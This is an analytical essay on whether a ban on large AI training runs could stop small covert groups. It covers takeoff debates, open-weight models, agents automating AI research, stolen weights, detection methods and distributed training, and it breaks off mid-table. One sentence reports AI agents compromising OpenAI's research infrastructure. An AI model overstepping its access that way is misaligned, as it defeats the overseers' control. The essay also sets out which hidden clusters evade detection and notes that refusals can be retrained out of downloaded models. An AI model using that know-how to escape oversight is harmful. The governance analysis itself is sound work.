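Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made a different objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already worth a lot of money. This would attract heavy investment and visibly speed up the economy. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He later listed Yudkowsky's belief that real AI would come from a small group among his reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's judgement. Byrnes first wrote that Christiano had called this a failed prediction, but changed the wording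 after Greenblatt pointed out that Christiano hadn't gone that far. Christiano did say that the idea of a small group quickly taking over the world looked "even more improbable and crazy" than before.

AI since 2008 has fit Christiano's view better, with enormous investment in systems that improve gradually. Greenblatt treats this investment as evidence of about two to one against a sudden breakthrough by a small team. Someone who had thought the two scenarios equally likely would now give the small team one chance in three. The evidence makes the small-team scenario meaningfully less likely but doesn't refute it, especially for Byrnes, who expects the next kind of AI to behave differently from today's.

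### Wouldn't somebody have found it already?

Thousands of clever people want to replace language models with something cheaper, and they haven't managed it. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a sudden leap that somebody could have made years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize (Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI in November 2026). He says a problem can stay open for a long time and still turn out to have a simple answer.

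This shows that late discoveries happen, but not that they are common. The suitcase is a weak example, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on luggage research. Byrnes relies mostly on the brain itself, which proves that researchers who study learning have missed something important but gives little indication of who will find it first.

### Would a clumsier version come first?

Greenblatt's reply updates Christiano's objection. Greenblatt expects somebody to have an inefficient version of the brain's method, needing perhaps a thousand times as much computing power, before anyone has the most efficient version. Companies with huge data centres would run the inefficient version first, probably combined with a language model. A big cluster would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

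He thought there was about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents would take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He added that this estimate wasn't very stable and that he might go a little higher out of respect for people who disagreed.

However, Greenblatt excluded scenarios in which governments were holding the bigger groups back. A ban would do exactly that, so his 3% estimate doesn't apply to one. The companies that win the race in his scenario couldn't legally run the inefficient version. This would protect everyone for as long as the method needed a big cluster, but it would also remove the public warning that Greenblatt expects. A small group would have a harder job than in his scenario, because it would have to reach the efficient version without seeing the inefficient one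 work.

Byrnes replies that something would have to keep the new method at a middling level through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think what that would be. Greenblatt answers that making the algorithm efficient would itself take a long time. He also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to get from weak to superhuman play, and he estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best human's.

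The same ratio would make a large difference to a group hiding from inspectors. If a legal cluster reached human level in 15 days, it would need 15 months for a run 30 times as large and 12 years for one 300 times as large. Go is only one game, and the ratio may be quite different for general intelligence. But the Go result suggests that a group able to match people on a small cluster might still be unable to far surpass them on it.

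### Is the brain's method really simple, or really different?

Researchers have tried alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that these roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most progress comes from scale rather than network design. Another reader answered that the limit might come from the approach they all share. These networks all learn in much the same way, by predicting the next piece of text, so replacing one with another doesn't test a new way of learning.

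Byrnes notes that LSTMs and transformers got different results from the same amount of computing, so the relationship between computing and performance depends on the method. Gundlach and colleagues also found a difference between the two, but the transformer's advantage in their experiments was greatest in large runs, while Byrnes's argument requires a method with an enormous advantage in small runs.

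Other critics doubt that the brain has a simple core. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, or around 750 megabytes of information. That is a small amount for describing a brain, but it leaves plenty of room for, say, 20 separate tricks, each of which might take years to discover. Evolution works by small steps, so each trick was presumably useful when it first appeared. An AI with half of them should then be fairly capable, and progress would be gradual. Greenblatt adds that about 30 pages could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers took years to develop them.

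Byrnes accepts that a half-finished version might work a bit, but he claims nobody would be impressed by it because language models would already do the same things better. Another commenter compared the problem to taking apart a modern steam engine and copying it piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through cruder machines that all worked, but the copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

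Ordinary networks might also learn like brains if people trained them differently. In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen proposes using a network far larger than its data seems to justify and adjusting its weights in unusually big steps. He predicts that it would perform poorly until near the end of training and then settle on a solution that generalises very well. If he is right, the missing idea might be a change to the training method, which more people could find. But a very large network needs a lot of memory, so a group with 16 chips might not be able to use one.

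### The argument in 2026

In February 2026, Byrnes added a historical argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He asks whether researchers working on a new kind of AI quickly get close to the best efficiency they can reach, or keep finding large improvements for thousands of person-years. If they get there quickly, a new kind of AI would go from first success to full power with little delay. He thinks language models fit this pattern because, by his count, their core learning algorithm has improved less than tenfold since the transformer took over.

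He admits that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way, and it relies on his low estimate of progress. That estimate leaves out better training data, which he doesn't expect brain-like AI to depend on.

Critics disputed the common argument that people's ability to learn from little data points to a better algorithm. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of words and word fragments. But the child has also spent 12 years seeing, touching and moving, with a brain already shaped by evolution. Methods that learn more from each example, such as having an AI imagine what would happen next, often use more computing. Some critics conclude that training a human-level AI would take at least a thousand times more computing than a gaming card could provide.

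Byrnes answered that people born deaf and blind miss nearly all of the usual sensory data and are still about as intelligent as anyone else. He also said that his low hardware figure comes mainly from his view of what the brain computes, not from how few examples it needs. His reply doesn't settle the dispute, which Carlsmith's wide range also left open.

The other development was the progress of language models. In 2025, Byrnes wrote that they would not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", and that everyone would find out quite soon. By early 2026 he admitted that they had become more capable than he would have guessed, and he had stopped saying that they would plateau. He still thinks they can't keep building new concepts on top of other new concepts for years without fresh human material, as generations of mathematicians have done.

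Greenblatt is less sure than Byrnes but doesn't dismiss a new paradigm. In 2025 he gave language models about a 65% chance of being the main route to fully automated AI research, if that arrives before 2035. He gave them only about 30% for superintelligence and said he was confused about the question.

If language models become dangerous before other kinds of AI do, the dangerous training runs will be large, and a ban on large runs would cover them. If Byrnes is right, the same ban would stop the kind of AI he considers less dangerous, and preventing the kind he fears more would depend mostly on the research restrictions. The ban would also give researchers more time to develop that second kind, since language models could no longer overtake it.

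### What evidence would count?

Byrnes's case would become much stronger if a small network that had never seen human text developed a language with real grammar, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language. A theory of the cortex that did something useful once programmed would also strengthen it, as would a new method that used a few chips to learn an unfamiliar job better than language models do, with a lead that grew as researchers added chips.

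A language model that built a billion-dollar company by itself would be strong evidence against his view, because he gave that as an example of what language models can't do. So would one that kept learning for months and produced a new field of science. If a brain-inspired method appeared but remained an expensive, moderately useful product run in large data centres for several years, Greenblatt and Christiano would have been right about the order of events.

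Ten years without news of the new method would be only weak evidence against Byrnes, because he expects it to look like a niche research topic until two years or less before superintelligence. Regulators also couldn't safely wait for a convincing demonstration, because on his most pessimistic guess they would have about a week to respond to it.

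## How far would existing AI models help a small actor?

Byrnes estimates the work remaining to reach superintelligence in years of human labor. A group that broke a ban now could use AI models for some of that work, because a ban on training would leave people with the models already trained. MIRI's draft treaty would let everyone keep using them, because Scher and colleagues considered the models of 2025 safe enough. Whether newer models are also safe enough depends on how much AI research they can do and how much hardware they need to do it.

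### A finished model is harder to control than a training run

Training a model involves processing trillions of words, while answering a user's request may involve only a few thousand. So, as Barnett points out, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors who look for large clusters have a good chance of noticing the training run but very little chance of noticing someone using the trained model.

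If somebody did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor what people run on their chips. Barnett writes that inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research or the design of biological weapons, or check that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to inspect small clusters too, and Barnett concludes that it would cost far less never to train such a model.

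How bad the situation is depends on who has the weights. If only the developer has them, the authorities can watch the developer, though a copy may have leaked before they started watching. If the developer has shared the weights with a few others, the police might stop them from spreading further but could never be sure of having succeeded. Barnett thinks that once thousands of strangers have downloaded the weights, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using them. He rates both creating and releasing a dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse.

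He also expects the temptation to be strongest for models that automate AI research, because a model that writes better training code looks like a useful product, while one that can design a plague frightens people immediately.

### What anyone can download

In early December 2026, the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured its lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

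Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Perhaps developers of open models tune them more closely to the public tests, in which case Raschka's figure may be slightly too low. Raschka notes that companies may also have had stronger private models all along.

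Even ten months is a short time by the standards of a treaty, and the gap used to be much larger. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, scored 39.9 on a combination of four tests, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 had almost caught up with GPT-4o.

The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the lag. Song (2026) reported in the Korean outlet Wikitree that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights. Raschka's catalogue lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion, of which the model uses 55 billion at a time. The table shows how much memory the weights alone would take. Storing them at half a byte each would lose some quality.

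| Model | Days behind | Memory at one byte per weight | H100s to hold it | Memory at half a byte | H100s to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 1.4 terabytes | 18 |
| Amazon Ergo | 177 | 1.1 terabytes | 14 | 0.55 terabytes | 7 |

So the best open model is slightly too large for a legal cluster of 16 H100s, while the second fits comfortably. This offers little protection, because the treaty limits clusters by computing speed, not memory. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so sixteen of them would hold Kimi with plenty of room left. An owner could also keep part of the model in ordinary computer memory and accept slower answers. Barnett mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as a possible defence against training across scattered machines, which would also make large models harder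 to run.

Storing the weights is trivial. Either model fits on a two-terabyte portable drive.

A group without the chips could pay a company to run the model. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to Kimi and $10 per million tokens of output (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But a company can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. A group with its own copy avoids these controls and can retrain the model to remove any refusals the developer put in.

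The group could also try to improve the model. The treaty would cap further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP, enough to train Ergo on about 300 billion more word fragments. Updating every weight in the usual way would take about 18 terabytes of memory, 14 times what 16 H100s have. The group would probably have to train a small set of extra weights instead, a common way to adapt a large model that takes much less memory.

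### How good are AI models at AI research?

The best public figures come from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to AI agents, which are models that work through a job by writing code, running it and reacting to the results. Between March and October, the estimated share that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

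Some of this improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over those months (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

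OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models, and credited those ideas to people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a more worrying sign for a ban than the success rates, because it concerns ideas for pre-training and not just the routine work around them.

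Earlier, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But it also reported that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that very little of the agents' output went to high-level planning. Such agents could therefore help a group a great deal if it had an expert, but without one it would have trouble choosing the tasks and noticing bad answers.

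Naam (2026) uses the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasters exaggerate what agents can do. By Naam's figures, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 12 minutes long inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes long inside Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks had suggested nearly 27 hours. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier.

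However, a clandestine group might not need 80% reliability. If a failed attempt costs a few dollars and a test quickly shows that it failed, the group can have ten agents try and keep the best result. Much small-scale AI research is like this because researchers measure success with a number, such as prediction error or training time. High reliability matters more for long projects, where an unnoticed early mistake ruins everything after it.

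Success on separate tasks also doesn't show whether research as a whole is going faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating this. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI was probably speeding up the company's progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

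The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. And Anthropic can test its agents' suggestions on an enormous number of chips, so even if 1.9 were reliable, we couldn't infer from it how much the same agents would help a group with 16 chips.

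### Agents with one chip

PostTrainBench, a test introduced in March 2026, comes closer to a small actor's position. Under its standard rules, an AI agent has ten hours on a single H100 to improve a small open-weight model without human help. The agent finds or writes the training data, chooses the method, runs the training and fixes its own mistakes.

Scores have risen quickly, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% in September 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 23.2%, when the test came out. By August 2026, Locus, a system from the company Intology, had reached 44.7%. When given more computing power than the test normally allows, Locus trained models that collectively did better than the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, which human staff at Alibaba tuned.

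Locus used Claude Opus 5, which scored only 34.1% without Locus's software around it. The improvement required no new model, so under a ban people could keep writing better software around old models for years, using hardly any chips and changing nothing that inspectors measure.

But the agents were adapting small models with known methods and aiming for performance that human developers had already achieved. Prime Intellect's agents also depended on other people's ideas. PostTrainBench is good evidence that a small group could automate the routine part of its work, but much weaker evidence about whether agents would find something like the transformer.

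### One mathematician and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a more impressive example of originality. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

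The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Five days after the release, there was a shorter version of 76,000 lines, which Rubinstein (2026) also checked in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

One expert with a frontier model can now solve a problem that nobody had solved in 167 years. Anyone who argues that a lone researcher could never make a historic discovery in AI methods has to explain why that field would be different.

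A mathematical proof needs no experiments. Its author can check each step with Lean, a proof-checking program, without owning a data centre. A new training method needs large tests, which reasoning alone has not yet replaced. Even in mathematics, results without a complete formal check can be wrong. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in October, a day after releasing them, because of a sign error.

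Alpöge also works at the company that makes Claude. An outsider would have to use whatever models that company sells, or an open-weight model from some months earlier. We can't tell from the lag on general benchmarks how far behind an open model would be on a problem this hard. A slightly weaker model might need much more guidance or never finish.

The expertise is easier to find outside the companies. Many university mathematicians could have guided a model through number theory, and some university researchers could guide one through machine learning. The proof is therefore most relevant to breakthroughs that depend on an idea somebody can check with few resources. If Byrnes is right that a simple learning method can be found in the theory of the cortex, and that a few chips would be enough to show its value, then a neuroscientist with a strong model would be in a position similar to Alpöge's.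 Someone trying to improve today's language models would still need to test their ideas at scale.

### Can cheap labour replace large experiments?

Agents would give a small group far more labour than it could recruit. If 16 H100s ran Ergo at a tenth of their useful speed, they would write roughly 15,000 word fragments a second, since each fragment takes about two operations for each of Ergo's 55 billion active weights. That would be enough to run 150 agents around the clock at 100 fragments a second each.

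In October, OpenAI's researchers each used an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per day, counting eight hours as a workday. The group's 150 agents, running around the clock, would put in 450 per day, as many as about 80 OpenAI researchers use. But OpenAI's agents are better, and they don't occupy the chips that its researchers need for experiments. The group would have to divide its 16 chips between agents and experiments. Holding one copy of Ergo takes seven, which leaves nine for testing what the agents propose.

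Buying the AI labour elsewhere would free the chips but cost a lot. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, five people would spend as much in six weeks as the whole cluster costs.

Would all this labour produce discoveries if the experiments stayed small? Economists treat it as a question about substitution. A farmer can replace workers with tractors, but a taxi firm with one car gains nothing from a second driver on the same shift. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which of these AI research resembles. They used a standard formula for research effort,

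F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is the compute available for research, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Labour can stand in for compute if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually limits research output, however many researchers there are.

To see how much depends on σ, give labour and compute equal weight, multiply the labour by 100 and leave the chips alone.

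| Elasticity (σ) | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make computing and labor good substitutes.

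Their second version counts experiments close to the size of the leading models instead of raw compute. Those models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's salary. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as companies do when they have no alternative. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

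The same 27 data points therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data is poor. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The headcounts include people who don't do research.

If the second version is right, a small actor working on today's kind of AI would have serious difficulty making progress. Whitfill and Wu discuss a researcher who can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of full size. For a model like Grok 4, one experiment of that size would occupy 16 H100s for a year. A hundred and fifty agents could spend that year planning further experiments, but they would get only one result. If the actor were working on a method that shows its advantage in small models, it could run thousands of tests in that time, and the agents' labour would be much more valuable.

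Existing AI models could greatly shorten the wait for a breakthrough. In the earlier illustration, where 1% of researchers carried on in secret, a discovery on the scale of the transformer took 1,000 years on average. Agents that made each hidden researcher ten times as productive would cut that to 100 years, and a hundredfold gain would cut it to ten. But if experiments are the bottleneck, agents would hardly shorten the wait.

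### Could the process feed itself?

A more alarming possibility is that AI improves the methods, the better methods produce better AI, and so on without any new chips. That is the small actor's dream, since new chips are what a ban would deny. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress of this kind would keep accelerating. In simplified notation the condition is

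a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The first, a, measures how past improvements in methods affect the discovery of new ones. In most industries a is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The other two describe the feedback loop through AI, with b measuring how much discovery speeds up when AI becomes more capable, and c measuring how much AI's capability rises when methods improve.

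Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived, so the loop can't yet sustain itself. They think the gain is growing and don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

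The 9% figure also suggests how much a small actor loses by using open models. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at eight points. At 9% a point, researchers with the best open model would be about half as productive as researchers with the best closed one, which is a modest handicap.

A review of this research, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cites higher estimates of the returns to research effort, with each doubling yielding between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of efficiency. Any value above 1 would be enough for acceleration once AI did all the research, but the review calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model but acknowledges that such compute could be a bottleneck.

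These models describe companies that can train each new generation of AI. A group with 16 H100s can't easily run the same feedback loop, because it benefits from a better training method only if it can train a better model than the one it downloaded. At first, it could improve only the software around the model and a small part of the weights. The full loop would start once the group's methods were efficient enough to train a strong successor on its own chips, and by then it would already have made most of the breakthrough the ban is meant to prevent.

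### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a model's weights would not have to wait for open models to catch up. The benefit of stealing the best released model is currently modest, because by Raschka's measure a comparable one will be free to download in about three months. Unreleased models may be further ahead, and if so, their weights would be more valuable.

A ban would stop open-weight developers from catching up, so a model three months ahead when training stopped would stay ahead of everything people could legally download. Stolen weights would keep their value for decades, and companies would have to guard them for as long. They might spend less money and effort on this, because the models would no longer be the basis of next year's products. Destroying the most dangerous models would reduce the risk, but no government could verify that a company in a rival country had destroyed every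 copy.

Insiders are as much of a concern as outsiders. Barnett notes that a developer could take weights out of secure hardware much more easily than anyone else could. AI agents are another possible weakness. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service under tighter restrictions.

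A small actor would still need enough memory to run a stolen model. Companies don't usually publish the size of their closed models, but Barnett considers it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

### Why the date of a ban matters

Governments can make most parts of a ban stricter later by lowering the training limit, hiring more inspectors and registering more chips. But they can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so every small actor will continue to have at least the best open model available on the day the ban starts.

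That minimum has been rising quickly. A ban in August 2025 would have left small actors with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, released that January. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released in September 2025, scored only 9.9% on PostTrainBench. A ban starting now would leave them with Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028. If it succeeds and open-weight developers remain three to six months behind, a similar system could become available for anyone to download between June and September 2028. This could take longer if OpenAI kept its system private, because other developers would have less to imitate.

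Governments would therefore have only a few months between seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model and losing any chance to contain it. Kimi's weights came out 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score, and a worldwide treaty would take longer than that to negotiate. Governments could act faster by stopping the publication of the strongest weights first and debating training limits later, although developers in every country would have to comply.

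Barnett recommends acting early because nobody can recognise the point of no return in advance. Early action is harder to win support for, since voters would be giving up future benefits because of a danger they haven't seen. But waiting also makes a halt politically harder, because more people will have something to lose from it as businesses, armies and ordinary users come to depend on AI.

The treaty's restrictions on research would also weaken over time, because they depend on keeping track of skilled people. Barnett warns that monitoring these people would achieve far less if a downloaded model could do their work.

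## Would a hidden project be noticed, and what would closer watching cost?

A group that broke the ban would have to buy hardware, power it, cool it and trust everyone involved to keep quiet. All of this leaves traces, which range from impossible to miss at a large data centre to almost none around a home computer. Somewhere between those sizes is a point below which the authorities would not notice a project.

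### What a project gives away

The electricity figures below cover only the chips, at 700 watts for each H100, and those for the home computer are rough guesses.

| Signal | 100,000 H100s | 16 H100s | One home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the chips | About $3 billion | About $500,000 | A few thousand dollars |
| Electricity | 70 megawatts | 11 kilowatts | Half a kilowatt |
| Heat and buildings | Visible from satellites | A hot room | Nothing unusual |
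| People who know | Hundreds or thousands | One to a few dozen | One |
| When the treaty's drafters expect to find it | First day | Within two years, if it is just over the limit | Never |

A buyer of 100,000 H100s has to deal with Nvidia or a big server maker, and Scher and colleagues propose that governments go through several years of those companies' sales records. A large site also needs many specialised parts besides chips, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that suppliers' documents could reveal an undeclared data centre. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers. An order that small looks like thousands of others, and the draft treaty allows it, so finding the buyer would not prove a violation.

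Sales records also omit chips acquired illegally. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China already. The lower figure would be enough for 6,250 clusters of 16 chips.

Chips also break. Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, according to the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). At that rate, 16 chips would have five or six failures in two years, and a group that couldn't make the repairs itself would need a repairer or replacements. Scher and colleagues want governments to watch the repair trade, among other markets.

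Electricity is the best signal of a large site. A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city and needs transmission lines that satellites can photograph. Generating the power on site would also be noticeable. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that 10,000 chips running on diesel would need about one tanker of fuel a day. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre.

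Nearly all this electricity becomes heat, which shows up in infrared images. Sites with more than 10,000 H100s usually have a large building, a substation and a distinctive heat signature. Satellite images are only somewhat useful for finding 1,000 chips and no help in finding 100. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as one fast home charger for an electric car.

Network traffic is a poor way to detect a hidden project of any size. A training run in one place sends little data over the internet. Several sites training one model together would have to exchange data, but Rahman estimates that each would need less than 40 megabits a second. The average American household can download at 310. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so inspectors could analyse only how much data moved and where it went. Rahman rates this kind of monitoring as very ineffective against both companies and states.

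Financial investigators look for spending that doesn't fit the spender. Rahman thinks they could easily spot a private company in a market economy that secretly bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware. But spending $500,000, about the price of a house, would probably be much harder to spot.

The remaining risk of exposure comes from the people involved. A large data centre needs researchers, electricians, cooling technicians and salespeople, any of whom might mention the project to someone who would report it. Suppose, for illustration, that each member of a secret project has a 3% chance of reporting it in any year. Over two years, a group of five would have a 26% chance of exposure and a group of 30 an 84% chance, while a project with 500 people would almost certainly be exposed. The risk would probably be lower for old friends who share a cause, and someone working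 alone has no colleagues who could report them.

AI agents weaken this signal. By the earlier estimate, a legal cluster could run about 150 copies of Amazon's open model around the clock, though this would leave no chips for experiments. A project with that much help may not need to advertise for programmers.

### Where detection stops working

The draft treaty gives governments 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but in its appendix on locating chips, Scher and colleagues expect the search to take until the end of the second year. They expect authorities to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100, and to find those of 16 to 100 last.

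A cluster of 90 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in about 130 days, so an owner who ignored the order to declare the cluster could finish five such runs before the search ended.

The appendix also rates how useful each detection method is for clusters of different sizes. Electricity monitoring is no longer rated useful below 10,000 chips, and satellites are no longer rated useful below 1,000. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the methods rated very useful to domestic authorities include black-market monitoring, sting operations and offers to buy or store people's chips. For a single H100, Scher and colleagues don't rate any method as even somewhat useful.

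*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable" because no known method could reliably find all such clusters worldwide. Roughly that much hardware was enough for half of the innovations Barnett studied.

Reliably finding every hidden project is a demanding standard. The police don't catch every burglar, and most people still don't burgle. But if 100 groups were doing forbidden research and the police found 90 of them, an excellent result for almost any other crime, ten groups would still be at work.

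*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends relying mainly on tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, which are hard to find. This should work well for chips made after the treaty begins. It does less about loose chips that people already own, and nothing about a legal cluster whose owner starts using it illegally.

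### Which checks would reach a small group?

Scher lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying restrictions on AI research or to make violations less likely. Seventeen of them apply to organisations or chips that the authorities already know about. For example, auditors could work full time inside former AI companies, monitoring software could run on employees' laptops, and an AI system could check all the code for signs of forbidden work. These measures might stop OpenAI from breaking the restrictions, but they wouldn't affect five people in a rented office whom the authorities didn't know about.

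Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. The model for rewards is a programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If a group's only asset were a $500,000 cluster, 30% would be $150,000, which might not be enough, so governments might have to offer a fixed sum instead. The draft treaty also offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but this would mostly help people who report on their own governments.

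Inspectors could interview researchers who used to work on frontier AI or now work on something close to it. The draft would also let governments track whether these researchers have jobs, so a well-known expert who resigned and took no other post might get a visit. A self-taught outsider wouldn't be among the researchers tracked.

Scher suggests adding lie detectors, but notes that scientists haven't established that they work as a screening tool. Even a fairly good test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that 70 of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the leading AI conferences were secretly breaking the ban, and that a test caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else. It would flag 56 guilty people and about 7,000 innocent ones. Scher would use such a test only as a reason to investigate further, but investigating that many people would take a lot of work.

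Undercover police could pose as chip dealers or as researchers looking for a project to join. This works on groups that still need something from strangers. If the police have a reason to search a suspect's home, they may well find notes, code and experiment logs, because research is hard to do without writing things down.

The treaty's challenge inspections would rarely help find a small group's project. They are meant for suspicious government sites, each one needs the agreement of both the United States and China, and inspectors could carry out at most 20 a year in any one country. National police forces would have to use ordinary warrants to deal with small groups, and some countries' police are much better than others'.

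A few offenders would reveal themselves. People who think the ban is wrong might publish their results to prove a point. Governments could look for such results by reading papers and public code, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with nuclear research, but by the time they found any, the method would already be public.

Reviewing the code of training runs at monitored sites may be the most useful check on a small group that wants to build something itself, even though it wouldn't find the group. A group that discovered a promising method on 16 chips would want to try it on 10,000. It couldn't do so if the only large clusters were under inspection and inspectors rejected any run that used an unfamiliar technique. Scher points out that code review doesn't help against anyone with a secret data centre, but a small actor doesn't have one. The group would still be dangerous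 if its method worked on its own chips, or if it gave the method to somebody with more chips.

### One model, many small clusters

A group could try to evade the limit on cluster size by spreading its chips over several sites. During training, chips in a data centre exchange data over links of 400 gigabits a second or more, so training large models over ordinary internet connections was long impractical. Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results.

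Rahman built a simulator to estimate how far an evader could get this way in two years if every site stayed within the original 16-chip limit and had a 100-megabit connection. The last column shows the size of an ordinary, well-balanced training run that would produce an equally good model.

| Target size of run (FLOP) | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent ordinary run (FLOP) |
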